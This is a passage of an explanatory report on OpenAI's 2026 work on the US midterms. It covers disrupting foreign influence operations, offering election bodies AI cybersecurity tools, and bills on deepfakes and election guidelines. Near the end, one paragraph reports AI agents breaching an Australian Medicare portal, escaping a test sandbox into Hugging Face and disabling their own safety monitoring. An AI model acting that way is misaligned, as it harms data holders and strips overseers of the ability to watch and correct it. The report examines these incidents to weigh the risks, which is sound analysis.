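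Intent is hard to judge from a post alone, but an AI company can also see what the user asked for. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a user, probably in China, who called the accounts they ran a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. A social media company would have seen only the comments, not the user's description of the accounts.

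### How an investigation works

OpenAI describes its enforcement only in general terms. According to its May plan, the company monitors product use with privacy safeguards in place, and several internal teams look for and investigate patterns of misuse. OpenAI can then restrict or end a user's access. The plan doesn't specify what triggers an investigation or how many accounts staff review.

The August report describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. OpenAI traced the posts to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. The users wrote their prompts in Russian, hid their location with VPNs and told ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues that they were Russian. OpenAI found the resulting posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram.

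Investigators also examined the institute's website, which OpenAI's models hadn't written. They sampled 36 articles linked to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The site credited one paper on migration to an Australian professor of food science. *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, adds some outside confirmation by reporting that the institute listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it.

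Linking one group of accounts to another takes more judgement. In the June case, OpenAI connected two groups on X partly because accounts from both had quoted the same post within a few hours. All the accounts quoting that post dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers. OpenAI also found images that had appeared in an older Chinese operation, but didn't consider this enough to prove a connection, which seems right because anyone can copy an image.

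OpenAI shared information about both of its October cases with the relevant authorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). It can also receive tips from outside. For Brazil's elections, it gave government authorities a dedicated portal for requests, while candidates and parties had to use its ordinary form for reporting content.

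### Measuring reach instead of output

AI makes it easy to produce thousands of posts, so the number of posts is a poor measure of an operation's effect. Analysts look for breakout, which means that content has spread beyond the operators' own accounts and reached real people. OpenAI uses the six-level Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he joined OpenAI.

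| Category | What it takes, in brief | OpenAI's 2026 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, no breakout | Chinese posts about data centres and tariffs |
| 2 | Several platforms without breakout, or one platform with it | Iranian social media comments |
| 3 | Several platforms, with breakout to real audiences | The International Burke Institute, at the low end |
| 4 | News media outside social platforms carry the content | Iranian articles |
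| 5 | Politicians or other prominent people amplify it | The Russian research centre |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or a risk of violence | None |

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) shows how much an operation's output and reach can differ. An operation using the name Newstop Africa had posted 50 videos on YouTube, where they were listed as having about 255,000 views in total. But its main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts there seemed to have more than four reposts. OpenAI found no evidence that people had re-shared the videos or that news media had cited them.

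One weakness of the scale is that it measures how far content travelled and who picked it up, rather than its effect on opinion or votes. A single reaction from a politician can therefore lift an operation several levels, even if nobody changed their mind.

### The Russian research centre in Latin America

OpenAI published both October cases on 8 October in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. It called the Russian one "Dark Clark", after Mia Clark, the invented leader of an organisation called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India.

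OpenAI concluded that Russian operators probably controlled the centre, based on reports the operators had written with ChatGPT that discussed staff wages, hiring and firing (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). The centre's employees were real people in Latin America who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, and they produced most of its research themselves.

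The operation mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, though some of its work concerned politics in Argentina and Bolivia. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In one fake clip, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians. In another, which appeared in Bolivia during anti-government protests in May, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the authorities were about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it.

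The operation's widest reach came from a hoax in Peru. The operators claimed to have posed as the regional education authority and emailed schools in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that a Peruvian outlet reported one such event. A Polish outlet then covered it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

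That reaction helped put the operation in Category 5, a level OpenAI had never assigned before. None of the five operations in its first report, in May 2024, had scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). This case doesn't suggest that AI had made influence operations much more powerful. A hoax email to schools would have been just as possible in 2010, and the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them use it for campaign content.

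The internal reports are also unreliable, because the operators took credit for events they had no part in. OpenAI warned against taking the operators' claims at face value and looked for matching press coverage. It didn't attribute the operation to a particular organisation, but noted the operators' strong interest in Politology, a reported successor to the influence network of the late Russian oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin.

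OpenAI took away one of the operators' tools and exposed their front organisation, but it cannot close a research centre with staff in another country. Johnson and The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) both overstate what a ban can do when they write that OpenAI "shut down" the operations.

### The Iranian journalists who didn't exist

The Iranian operation, which OpenAI called "Bogus Bylines", relied much more on AI. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles in English and write pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the seven names in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. They dated from July 2025 to October 2026, an average of about six a month.

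OpenAI didn't name the outlets, but reporters identified some. The fake authors had written for Middle East Monitor, a British site, and for Daily Kos, a progressive American site with a community section where anyone with an account can post without prior review. According to NPR, NBC News counted at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors at Middle East Monitor, which later removed their author pages.

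OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 because they had reached genuine publications, which is weak evidence of how many people read them. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but only a fraction would have seen any given article, and Johnson reports that the stories often drew few comments or reactions. The operators also produced batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted little attention.

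Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought a similar operation would have struggled much more a few years ago. The Iranian case is better evidence of AI's contribution than the Russian one, despite its lower rating, because the writing got the articles past editors.

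The activity looked to OpenAI like the work of a commercial firm hired to run a campaign, but OpenAI couldn't identify the firm or its client.

### Chinese posts about data centres and tariffs

The two China-linked clusters in OpenAI's June report produced a lot of content but had almost no audience. Users in the "Data Center Bandwagon" cluster posed as Americans from various backgrounds and posted on X that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. They asked ChatGPT for short comments and comic strips, and posted them with links to real news stories. OpenAI believes the users worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients.

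They also used ChatGPT to edit work reports. One analysed how Facebook detects fake accounts and recommended building believable everyday personas and keeping backup accounts. ChatGPT refused when they asked for personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident.

The "Tech and Tariffs" cluster criticised American tariffs and technology policy. Its users asked for cartoons that showed only President Trump, not China or its leader, Xi Jinping. OpenAI linked the cluster to X accounts that falsely claimed someone had stolen their ChatGPT data.

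OpenAI has a commercial interest in how it presents these cases, because it needs data centres and the posts attacked them. Publicity about a Chinese campaign could make residents who worry about their bills look as if it had fooled them. OpenAI partly guards against this in the report by calling the debate legitimate and saying that the operators exploited public concern about energy prices.

### How close these operations came to the midterms

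OpenAI's June report names no candidate, party or race that the Chinese posts tried to help or harm in the midterms, though the posts' subjects, electricity prices and tariffs, can affect how people vote. The Russian research centre worked in Latin America. The operation behind the Burke Institute had Telegram channels focused on the United States, including one called "American Observer" that posed as an American outlet, but OpenAI's August report doesn't mention the midterms. The Iranian operation's secondary interest in American politics is the closest any of these operations came to targeting the midterms.

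None of the operations is known to have given Americans false voting dates or urged them not to vote. All the operations came from abroad, although OpenAI also bans domestic interference.

### The Election Operations Center

OpenAI set up its Election Operations Center to bring several teams together for the end of the campaign. 陈 (2026) reported in *OpenAI与Anthropic首次设立“选举作战室”，严防中期选举虚假信息*, for the Chinese news site The Paper, that this was the first time either OpenAI or Anthropic had opened an election "war room". OpenAI's Josh Lawson said the aim was to "respond quickly to emerging issues" and enforce the company's policies as people voted. He also told NBC, in remarks quoted by WPXI, that the center would help users find reliable information on when, where and how to vote.

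Parks says another purpose is to prevent OpenAI's models from acting in a "rogue" way. Social media companies, which used war rooms in earlier elections, mostly had to worry about their users, but OpenAI also has to watch for harmful actions by its models that no user asked for.

In the published remarks, Lawson didn't say how many people worked in the center. It was due to stay active until all votes were counted, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any findings from it by early December. In 2024, OpenAI reported from its election monitoring that it had seen no US election operation use its models to attract viral engagement or build a lasting audience. A similar statement on the midterms would be useful, even if the center found nothing serious.

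On election day, Newton called war rooms an "old playbook" in Platformer and asked whether they were working. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell whether its center is. A fair assessment would need a list of the incidents staff handled, how long each took to resolve, and which ones journalists or election officials noticed first.

A war room is probably most useful for sudden problems, such as a new trick for getting realistic election images out of ChatGPT. The day before an election, it matters a great deal whether staff can change a safeguard within an hour or need a week. A war room is much less suited to finding covert operations. The Iranian articles had been appearing for more than a year before OpenAI exposed them, and a team that assembles in late October has little time to uncover a similar operation before the vote.

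### Operations OpenAI can't see

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in about two and a half years, but the number it missed is unknown. The operators it catches may be unusually careless. Linvill said that the Russians were using ChatGPT to save work, and that this helped get them caught.

Like campaigns, more careful operators can avoid OpenAI's monitoring by running freely downloadable "open-weight" models on their own computers. OpenAI reported in February that China's strategy for what Chinese officials call "cyber special operations" emphasises running Chinese open-weight models locally. In June, OpenAI found it ironic that the two Chinese clusters had used American AI to criticise American AI, and couldn't explain why they had done so.

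Operators can also split the work between several companies' products. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI described a returning operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. In the network behind the "Tech and Tariffs" posts, the accounts spreading the false story about stolen ChatGPT data didn't seem to use text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI identified those accounts separately, then linked them to the operation partly because they interacted with accounts that did use its models' text.

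Comparing several companies' findings would give a rough estimate of how many operations each one misses. If two companies search independently, the total number of operations is approximately n₁ × n₂ / m, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each company finds and m is the number they both find. If OpenAI found 30, another company found 20 and 10 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 60. The real total would probably be higher, because companies exchange tips, which increases the overlap, and neither can see an operation that runs entirely on the operators' own computers.

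## Cybersecurity tools for election systems

Banning accounts does little against an attacker who uses another company's model, so OpenAI also offered election bodies AI tools to find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers could exploit them. By early December 2026, OpenAI had not named anyone who accepted the offer or any flaw the tools had helped fix.

### Five systems an attacker might target

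American elections run on several computer systems with different owners, and OpenAI's offer reaches some of those owners much more directly than others.

| System | Who is responsible for it | What OpenAI offers them |
|---|---|---|
| Voting machines and ballot scanners | Manufacturers write the software; local offices usually run the machines | Free tools for registered manufacturers |
| Voter registration databases | Mostly state election offices, some with an outside vendor | Free tools for state election authorities |
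| Electronic pollbooks, the tablets that poll workers use to check voters in | Local offices, mostly with software from vendors | Possibly help through OpenAI's work with election service vendors |
| Results websites | State and local offices | Free tools for state authorities; local governments can apply for subsidised access |
| Office email | The office itself or its county's IT department | The same as for results websites |

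An attack on one election system doesn't automatically affect the others. The Brennan Center notes that registration databases are separate from the equipment that counts votes, so breaking into a database would not let an attacker change the count. Nearly all votes now also have a paper record as a backup, up from three quarters in 2016, according to the Brennan Center's *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks* (2026).

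Attackers can do harm without touching a ballot. If they delete voters from the registration database, those voters may have to cast provisional ballots, which officials count only after confirming eligibility. A hacked results website could temporarily show the wrong winner. Attackers often get in through email, and a stolen password lets them send false instructions in a county clerk's name. Route Fifty's *Hackers are already laying groundwork to disrupt the 2026 midterms, research says* (2026) covered a warning from the security firm Check Point about phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords) against campaigns and local governments.

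A tool that repairs source code is most useful to whoever owns the code. A county clerk can't rewrite the email program or the ballot scanner's software, so a clerk gains more from the low-cost measures the Brennan Center lists, such as automatic updates, a second login step and phishing training.

### Daybreak and its two main tools

In May 2026, OpenAI launched Daybreak, its umbrella programme for defensive cybersecurity work. The election offer that month consisted of two parts of Daybreak.

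Codex Security reads a program's source code, looks for flaws an attacker could exploit, and proposes fixes. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches 'Daybreak' to Help Build Secure By Design Software* reported that it was available only as a research preview at the time.

Through Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI relaxes its models' limits on cybersecurity help for defenders it has vetted. The limits exist because a request to demonstrate that a flaw is real could come from a manufacturer or a criminal. CyberScoop reported three levels of access at launch: the general GPT-5.5 model, the same model with Trusted Access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for authorised attempts to break into a system.

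By September, OpenAI had divided access into Daybreak Blue, which uses its main models for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red, which gives approved organisations specialised models. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) counted 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. OpenAI hasn't said which level it offered to election bodies.

### From a flaw to an installed fix

Suppose a ballot scanner crashes when it loads a damaged file from a memory card, and an attacker could use the crash to take control of the scanner. The flaw is invented, but a fix would have to go through roughly these steps:

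1. **Finding it.** The manufacturer runs Codex Security on the scanner's source code. The tool notices that the program never checks the size of the file.
2. **Confirming it.** Codex Security tries to cause the crash in an isolated copy of the software. Only flaws it can reproduce count as validated, according to Vaughan (2026), in *OpenAI Daybreak and Codex Security*, which saves engineers from chasing false alarms.
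3. **Writing the fix.** The tool proposes a change to specific lines of code. It doesn't apply the change itself, so an engineer has to review it.
4. **Laboratory review.** The manufacturer sends the change to an accredited test laboratory. If the laboratory agrees that the change is minor ("de minimis"), it forwards it to the Election Assistance Commission (EAC). A bigger change needs fresh testing and certification.
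5. **Approval.** The EAC approves the change, and some states then do their own review. Minnesota, for example, requires recertification unless an independent tester has found the change to be minor.
6. **Installation.** Local staff update every scanner, usually by hand because the machines are offline, and run test ballots through them again.

Voters get no protection until the last step is complete. OpenAI wrote in June that vulnerability reports "on their own, do not protect anyone". AI can greatly speed up the first three steps, but it can do little to shorten a laboratory's queue or help a county that has only two technicians for 400 scanners.

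Federal certification is voluntary for manufacturers, but those that join must follow the programme's procedures, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.1* (2024), a draft revision. Many states require or rely on certification, so a manufacturer can't release a patch overnight. The delay is meant to keep hurried changes from introducing new faults into equipment that counts votes.

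The Election Assistance Commission's *Software De Minimis Changes* (2019) treats a software change as minor only if, among other conditions, a laboratory can review it in less than about 100 hours. OpenAI's October update came out ten working days before the election, or 80 hours for one full-time reviewer. Several reviewers might have finished checking a small fix in time, and an older commission manual allows provisional emergency modifications before an election. But the manufacturer would still have had to find the flaw, write the fix and install it on the machines while early voting was under way. Realistically, the October offer could help secure voting equipment only for elections in 2027 and later.

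Websites, email and registration databases don't go through this certification, so their owners can often install a fix within hours or days. The Election Assistance Commission (EAC) evaluates other election technology under a separate programme, which began in April 2024 under its *Election Supporting Technology Evaluation Program Manual Version 1.0* (2024). If OpenAI's tools made any difference before 3 November, it was most likely in these systems.

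Election offices can take years to install an available fix. In 2022, researchers found a flaw in Dominion scanners that lets someone put shuffled ballot records back in the order people voted. The flaw can't be used to change votes, but combining the reordered records with other public records can reveal how individuals voted. Fortune's *It's really embarrassing that this is still a possibility* (2026), an AP story, reported in September that many places had installed an update but Georgia, the only state that uses the system statewide, had not.

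AI has made that delay riskier. Max Springer, a Princeton researcher, gave the 2022 research to a publicly available AI assistant, which undid the shuffling of records from Georgia's May primary. After adding other records, Springer could match most ballots to specific voters. Georgia officials said they had taken steps to limit the harm. A better tool for finding flaws would not have helped, because the state had known about this one for four years.

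### How the offer grew from May to October

OpenAI's May offer of Codex Security and Trusted Access covered only registered manufacturers, with briefings for state authorities, and didn't mention a price.

On 3 September, OpenAI began a broader programme, committing $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for organisations that provide essential services, and aimed for them to use it within six months. State and local governments were eligible, so a county could apply and use the tools to check its election office's systems, although OpenAI did not design the programme for elections.

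OpenAI also started a training pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which shares warnings about cyberattacks among public bodies. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) described it as training for state and local defenders. The first group was to come from the public sector and water systems, and OpenAI didn't mention election offices.

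On 20 October, OpenAI announced free access for both manufacturers and state election authorities. It also said it was working with election service vendors, but did not name them or describe the work. That work could matter a lot for small counties, many of which buy pollbook software or results pages from a vendor. The update still included no specific offer for the local offices that run most of the voting.

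### Who accepted and what they fixed

OpenAI hasn't said how many manufacturers or states accepted its offer, and none appears to have announced a fix that resulted from it. Some secrecy is sensible, since naming an unfixed flaw would help attackers. But OpenAI could publish totals without naming anyone, as it already does for open-source software.

According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, its open-source work covers 65 projects and has produced 1,885 findings, 661 patches and 458 fixes that the projects' maintainers accepted. About a quarter of the findings have led to an accepted fix so far. The rest aren't necessarily failures, since some may turn out not to be real flaws and others may still be waiting for a patch. Because a finding doesn't always lead to a fix, the number of fixes that election offices have installed would be a better measure of the election offer than the number of flaws found.

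In *Cybersecurity experts are using AI to help secure election infrastructure*, McLaughlin (2026) reported for NPR that experts had used AI to find a bug in a logistics system that an independent election information agency uses. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how well AI can find bugs in ballot scanners.

### Stronger attackers and less federal help

A month after the midterms, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). It reported that both OpenAI models had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

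The result suggests that an attack that once needed a skilled team could soon cost less than a plane ticket for anyone who gets hold of a similar model without safeguards. It doesn't mean that any ChatGPT user could break into a state election office, because the institute turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

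Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also reported "a marked rise" in real AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers used cheap open models or illegally resold access. The centre found that the attacks were faster and cheaper but not novel, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

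That fits the Brennan Center's view in April that AI changes the scale of the threat to elections more than its nature. *Securing the Vote Against Autonomous AI*, an essay from May, is more urgent, arguing that officials should assume hostile governments already have models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April. Both lead to much the same advice, which is to install updates quickly.

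Election offices lost much of their federal cybersecurity help. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency responsible for this work, lost about 1,000 employees, and the government cut $10 million from two cybersecurity initiatives. ABC News' *40 days to midterms* (2026) reported that several secretaries of state could no longer get CISA's penetration tests, in which experts try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Minnesota expected to pay private companies about $250,000 for such tests. CISA published an election security plan on 24 September, but many officials thought it came too late.

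Experiences varied by state. Kris Warner, West Virginia's Republican secretary of state, said CISA had continued to check the state's public websites for free. Missouri's Republican secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, told NOTUS he wasn't worried about losing federal support, even though attackers were trying to get into the state's election files every day.

Local election offices had fewer alternatives. Federal money for software that monitors their computers for intruders ended on 1 October 2025, and free coverage for existing users ends on 31 December 2026, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Election Security Tools & Resources*. The Spokesman-Review reported in November 2025 that a free information-sharing centre for election offices had become part of a larger paid membership. In the Brennan Center's 2026 survey, 75% of local election officials said their state or local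 government had provided nothing extra to make up for the federal cuts.

OpenAI's tools can replace part of what these offices lost, mainly the testing, but not the intelligence briefings about foreign attackers or the national situation room that CISA used to run on election day. Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the agency would be largely absent on 3 November.

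### Cyber incidents during the midterms

The clearest documented attack hit Washington State's online map of ballot drop boxes. KIRO 7's *WA midterm election 2026* (2026) reported on election day that a sharp increase in traffic had taken the page down and that the state had since restored it. Secretary of State Steve Hobbs called it a cyberattack.

*Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described the failed attempts and five election-day traffic spikes on a state's drop box locator. This was probably the same state.

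In Washington, where 72% of voters use drop boxes, a missing map of the boxes can lead to uncounted votes. About 20,000 ballots in the state's August primary went uncounted because postal problems made them arrive too late, so a voter who gives up on finding a box and mails the ballot instead risks missing the deadline. ChatGPT could have helped in a different way, by telling voters where the boxes were, since Democracy Works' data includes their locations.

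Codex Security would probably not have prevented the outage, because flooding a website with traffic doesn't require a flaw in its code. The usual defence is to spread the site across many servers and filter out the junk requests.

As of early December, there appear to be no publicly known attacks that changed a vote count. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*, reported on election day that equipment problems in New York and Florida had prompted unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering with the vote. Ordinary malfunctions can damage trust, so finding bugs is useful even when no attacker is involved.

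### Giving defenders the tools first

OpenAI argues that defenders have limited time to fix their systems before attackers have equally powerful AI. The faster an election office can install fixes, the more it gains from that head start.

Suppose a manufacturer finds a flaw in its scanners today, attackers find it in 60 days, and the fix takes 90 days to reach every scanner, leaving some exposed for up to 30 days. Finding the flaw a week earlier would cut that to 23 days, while shortening review and installation by 30 days would eliminate the exposure. Early access is useful, but extra laboratory staff and county technicians might do more to protect voting equipment.

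Small counties need the most help with election security but are the least able to use it. In a November 2026 article, Bode and Groome describe research by Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who found a large communication gap between AI companies and election officials. Even officials with access to AI may lack the skills and time to use it. A list of 50 possible weaknesses doesn't help a clerk who has no security staff, and it might distract the clerk from the one that matters.

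States and vendors are better placed to do this work for counties. OpenAI partly recognises this by also supplying its cyber models through security companies' products and services. One of the bills it endorsed would have the EAC write voluntary AI guidelines, which could help smaller offices decide what to adopt.

**Dependence on one company.** The September subsidy is due to run out around March 2027, well before the next presidential election, and OpenAI gave no end date for the free election offer. A state that builds its testing around Daybreak could face a bill it can't pay. Manufacturers that all use the same model may also all miss the same flaw.

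Offices could reduce both risks by keeping their test results in a form that other tools can read and by using a second company's model for the most important systems. But their choice of models is limited. Whelan (2026), in *AI Didn't Create the Election Infrastructure Problem. It Just Made It Urgent*, noted in August that Anthropic had not invited any election body or election technology vendor to join its programme for early access to Mythos. Whelan proposes a neutral, non-commercial go-between that election bodies and AI companies would both trust. That would suit small jurisdictions better than 10,000 separate applications, though it would need funding.

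In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 20 October, the day it updated its election plan, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

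These incidents are a strong reason not to give an OpenAI agent unrestricted access to a live registration database shortly before an election. They are a much weaker objection to having Codex Security examine a copy of a scanner's code, on a computer with no internet connection to the manufacturer's other systems and no real passwords, with an engineer approving every change. Election offices should insist on conditions like these and on a record of everything the agent did. That record would also help officials answer the inevitable claim that an AI company had tampered with the voting machines.

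## The US bills OpenAI endorsed and what they would require

OpenAI endorsed two bills. One would ban people from knowingly distributing deceptive AI-generated images, recordings and videos of federal candidates. The other would have the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) write voluntary AI guidelines for election offices. Neither bill would require OpenAI to do anything, and neither had become law by the midterms.

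### What the deepfake bill would ban

Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (S. 1213) on 31 March 2025. Her co-sponsors were the Republicans Josh Hawley and Susan Collins and the Democrats Chris Coons and Michael Bennet.

The bill covers images, audio and video, but not text. To count as deceptive, an item must be AI-generated or AI-altered and appear authentic. It must also mislead a reasonable person, either by giving a fundamentally different impression from the original or by showing someone doing or saying something they didn't. Where the item appears also matters, so a clip could be deceptive on a fake news site but not on a comedian's account. The ban applies only to "materially" deceptive media, but the bill doesn't define "materially".

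S. 1213 would bar any person, political committee or other entity from knowingly distributing such media to influence an election or raise money. The ban would apply only if the media shows a candidate for federal office or is part of a "federal election activity", a term from campaign finance law. The relevant part of its definition covers public communications that refer to a clearly identified federal candidate and support or attack one, according to *Federal election activity* in the government's online regulations (eCFR). A name, a photograph or an unambiguous phrase such as "the incumbent" is enough to identify a candidate, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Making electioneering communications*.

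Under S. 1213, only a candidate whom the media shows or concerns could sue. The candidate could seek damages and a court order to stop the distribution, and courts would have to prioritize requests for such an order. The candidate would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require. The court could make the loser pay the winner's legal fees, so it could be expensive for a candidate to sue over a joke and lose. The Federal Election Commission could presumably enforce the bill as well, because it would become part of the main campaign finance law.

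The bill has three exceptions:

- Broadcasters and streaming services may show the media in genuine news coverage if they clearly acknowledge doubts about its authenticity.
- Newspapers, magazines and news sites may publish it if they clearly state that it doesn't accurately represent the candidate.
- Satire and parody are exempt, with no label required.

### Four cases under S. 1213

The invented candidates Reyes and Holt have been running for governor, so S. 1213 wouldn't protect either of them. Suppose they are running for the US Senate instead.

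If Holt's campaign posted an AI-generated video of Reyes, a rival candidate, offering a donor a government contract, Reyes could sue under the bill, which is meant for such cases. But if the video appeared on the Saturday before the election, Reyes would have to find out who posted it, show that it is AI-generated and get a court order by Tuesday. Holt could also avoid the ban by misleadingly cutting a real speech by hand, because the bill covers only AI-generated or AI-altered media.

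A retired teacher sends the same video to 300 friends because she thinks it is real. She wants to influence the election, but the word "knowingly" probably protects her, since courts usually read it to mean that someone knew the facts that made their conduct wrongful. It might also mean only that she knew she was sharing a video. Minnesota's deepfake law is stricter because it also covers people who "reasonably should know" that an item is fake, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026).

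If Reyes's campaign sent the teacher proof that the video was fake and the teacher posted it again, her defence would be much weaker. Until then, Reyes could do little about the teacher's copy or any copies spread by other people who believed the video.

**A labelled parody.** A comedian posts a video titled "Parody" in which an AI version of Reyes promises to tax sunlight. The bill exempts the video. If someone reposts it without the title, the new audience might take it seriously, and the bill doesn't make clear whether it would still count as parody. The issue has already come up in Minnesota, where a federal appeals panel found that the state's ban didn't cover a fake Kamala Harris advertisement because its title included the word "parody". HLLI (2026), the legal group representing the advertisement's creator, Christopher Kohls, objected that the word never appears in the video.

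S. 1213 wouldn't cover a post with a realistic fake picture of an unnamed poll worker feeding extra ballots into a scanner, because no federal candidate appears and the post doesn't mention one. Adding the caption "Holt's people at work" would identify a candidate, but the bill probably still wouldn't cover an ordinary social media post, since federal rules generally don't treat unpaid internet posts as public communications. It probably would cover a paid advertisement with the same picture and caption. A fake poster with the wrong election date would also be legal under the bill if it didn't mention a candidate.

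OpenAI's stylization rule has the opposite gap. It covers pictures of ballot stuffing but not a realistic picture of Holt taking an envelope of cash. S. 1213 would cover the picture of Holt, but only after someone had distributed it.

### Whether either bill binds AI companies

Bernard observed in June that neither bill appears to burden the companies whose models make the content, and the bills' texts support this. S. 2346, the guidelines bill, gives duties only to the EAC. S. 1213 restricts distribution and doesn't require an image generator to refuse a request, mark its output or keep records. When ChatGPT returns a picture to the person who asked for it, OpenAI isn't distributing it to voters and normally isn't trying to influence the race.

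One possible exception is a chatbot that publishes its own output. xAI's Grok, for example, can post images directly on the social network X, so its developer arguably both makes and distributes them. Even then, a candidate would have to prove that the company acted knowingly and intended to influence an election or raise money. That would be very difficult if the post was an automatic reply to a user.

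OpenAI said both bills "would advance transparency". This is a poor description of S. 1213, which requires disclosure only from news organisations that want to use an exception. The description fits California's AI Transparency Act much better, because that act requires AI companies to mark their images.

Holding the person who posts a fake liable makes sense because that person knows its purpose. But a company that readily makes realistic fakes also contributes to the harm, and it can refuse to make the picture in the first place. The endorsement required little sacrifice from OpenAI, so it is weak evidence of how the company would react to a law restricting its own products.

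A different bill would require online platforms to remove deepfakes of people who hadn't licensed the use of their image, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). This appears to be the NO FAKES Act, a general bill on AI imitations of people that OpenAI has also supported.

### Voluntary guidelines for election offices

Klobuchar introduced the *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act* (2025), or S. 2346, on 17 July 2025 with Collins and the Arizona Democrat Mark Kelly. The EAC would have 60 days after the bill became law to publish guidelines, in consultation with the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They would have to cover:

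- the risks and benefits of using AI to run elections
- the cybersecurity risks AI creates for election offices
- the effect of AI-generated information on the sharing of accurate election information, and how offices should respond
- the effect of AI-generated information on the spread of election disinformation

A county clerk could use such guidelines to decide whether to let staff translate voter notices with a chatbot, or what to do when a chatbot gives voters the wrong polling place. The guidelines would be voluntary, and the bill provides no money for training or staff.

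If the bill had become law on the day OpenAI endorsed it, the guidelines would have been due on 26 July, early enough to help with the midterms. S. 2346 also requires a study of AI in the 2024 elections by 31 July 2026, a date that has now passed. The EAC would then review its guidelines in light of the study, but the bill doesn't require regular updates after that, so the guidelines could soon be out of date given how quickly AI changes.

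The EAC could write AI guidelines without a new law, so the bill's main benefit would be to give it a deadline and a list of subjects. Senator Amy Klobuchar argued in a statement from her office, *Klobuchar, Collins & Kelly Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Provide AI Guidelines*, that officials need comprehensive guidelines.

### Where the bills stand

Both bills were still with the Senate Rules Committee in the summer of 2026, according to LegiScan's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* and PolicySoup's *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act*. Neither appears to have received a vote by early December. Representative Johnson of Texas introduced a House version of the deepfake bill in September 2025. All three bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

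In 2024 the Rules Committee approved the guidelines bill unanimously and an earlier version of the deepfake bill by nine votes to two, but neither became law.

Two other members of Congress, Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna, both California Democrats, took a different approach in July 2026 by reintroducing the AI Ads Act. It would extend an existing ban on fraudulently misrepresenting candidates to AI-generated content, and would no longer require the misrepresentation to be "damaging", according to *US Lawmakers Propose Ban on Deceptive AI Campaign Ads* (2026). According to the same article, 30 states have similar laws.

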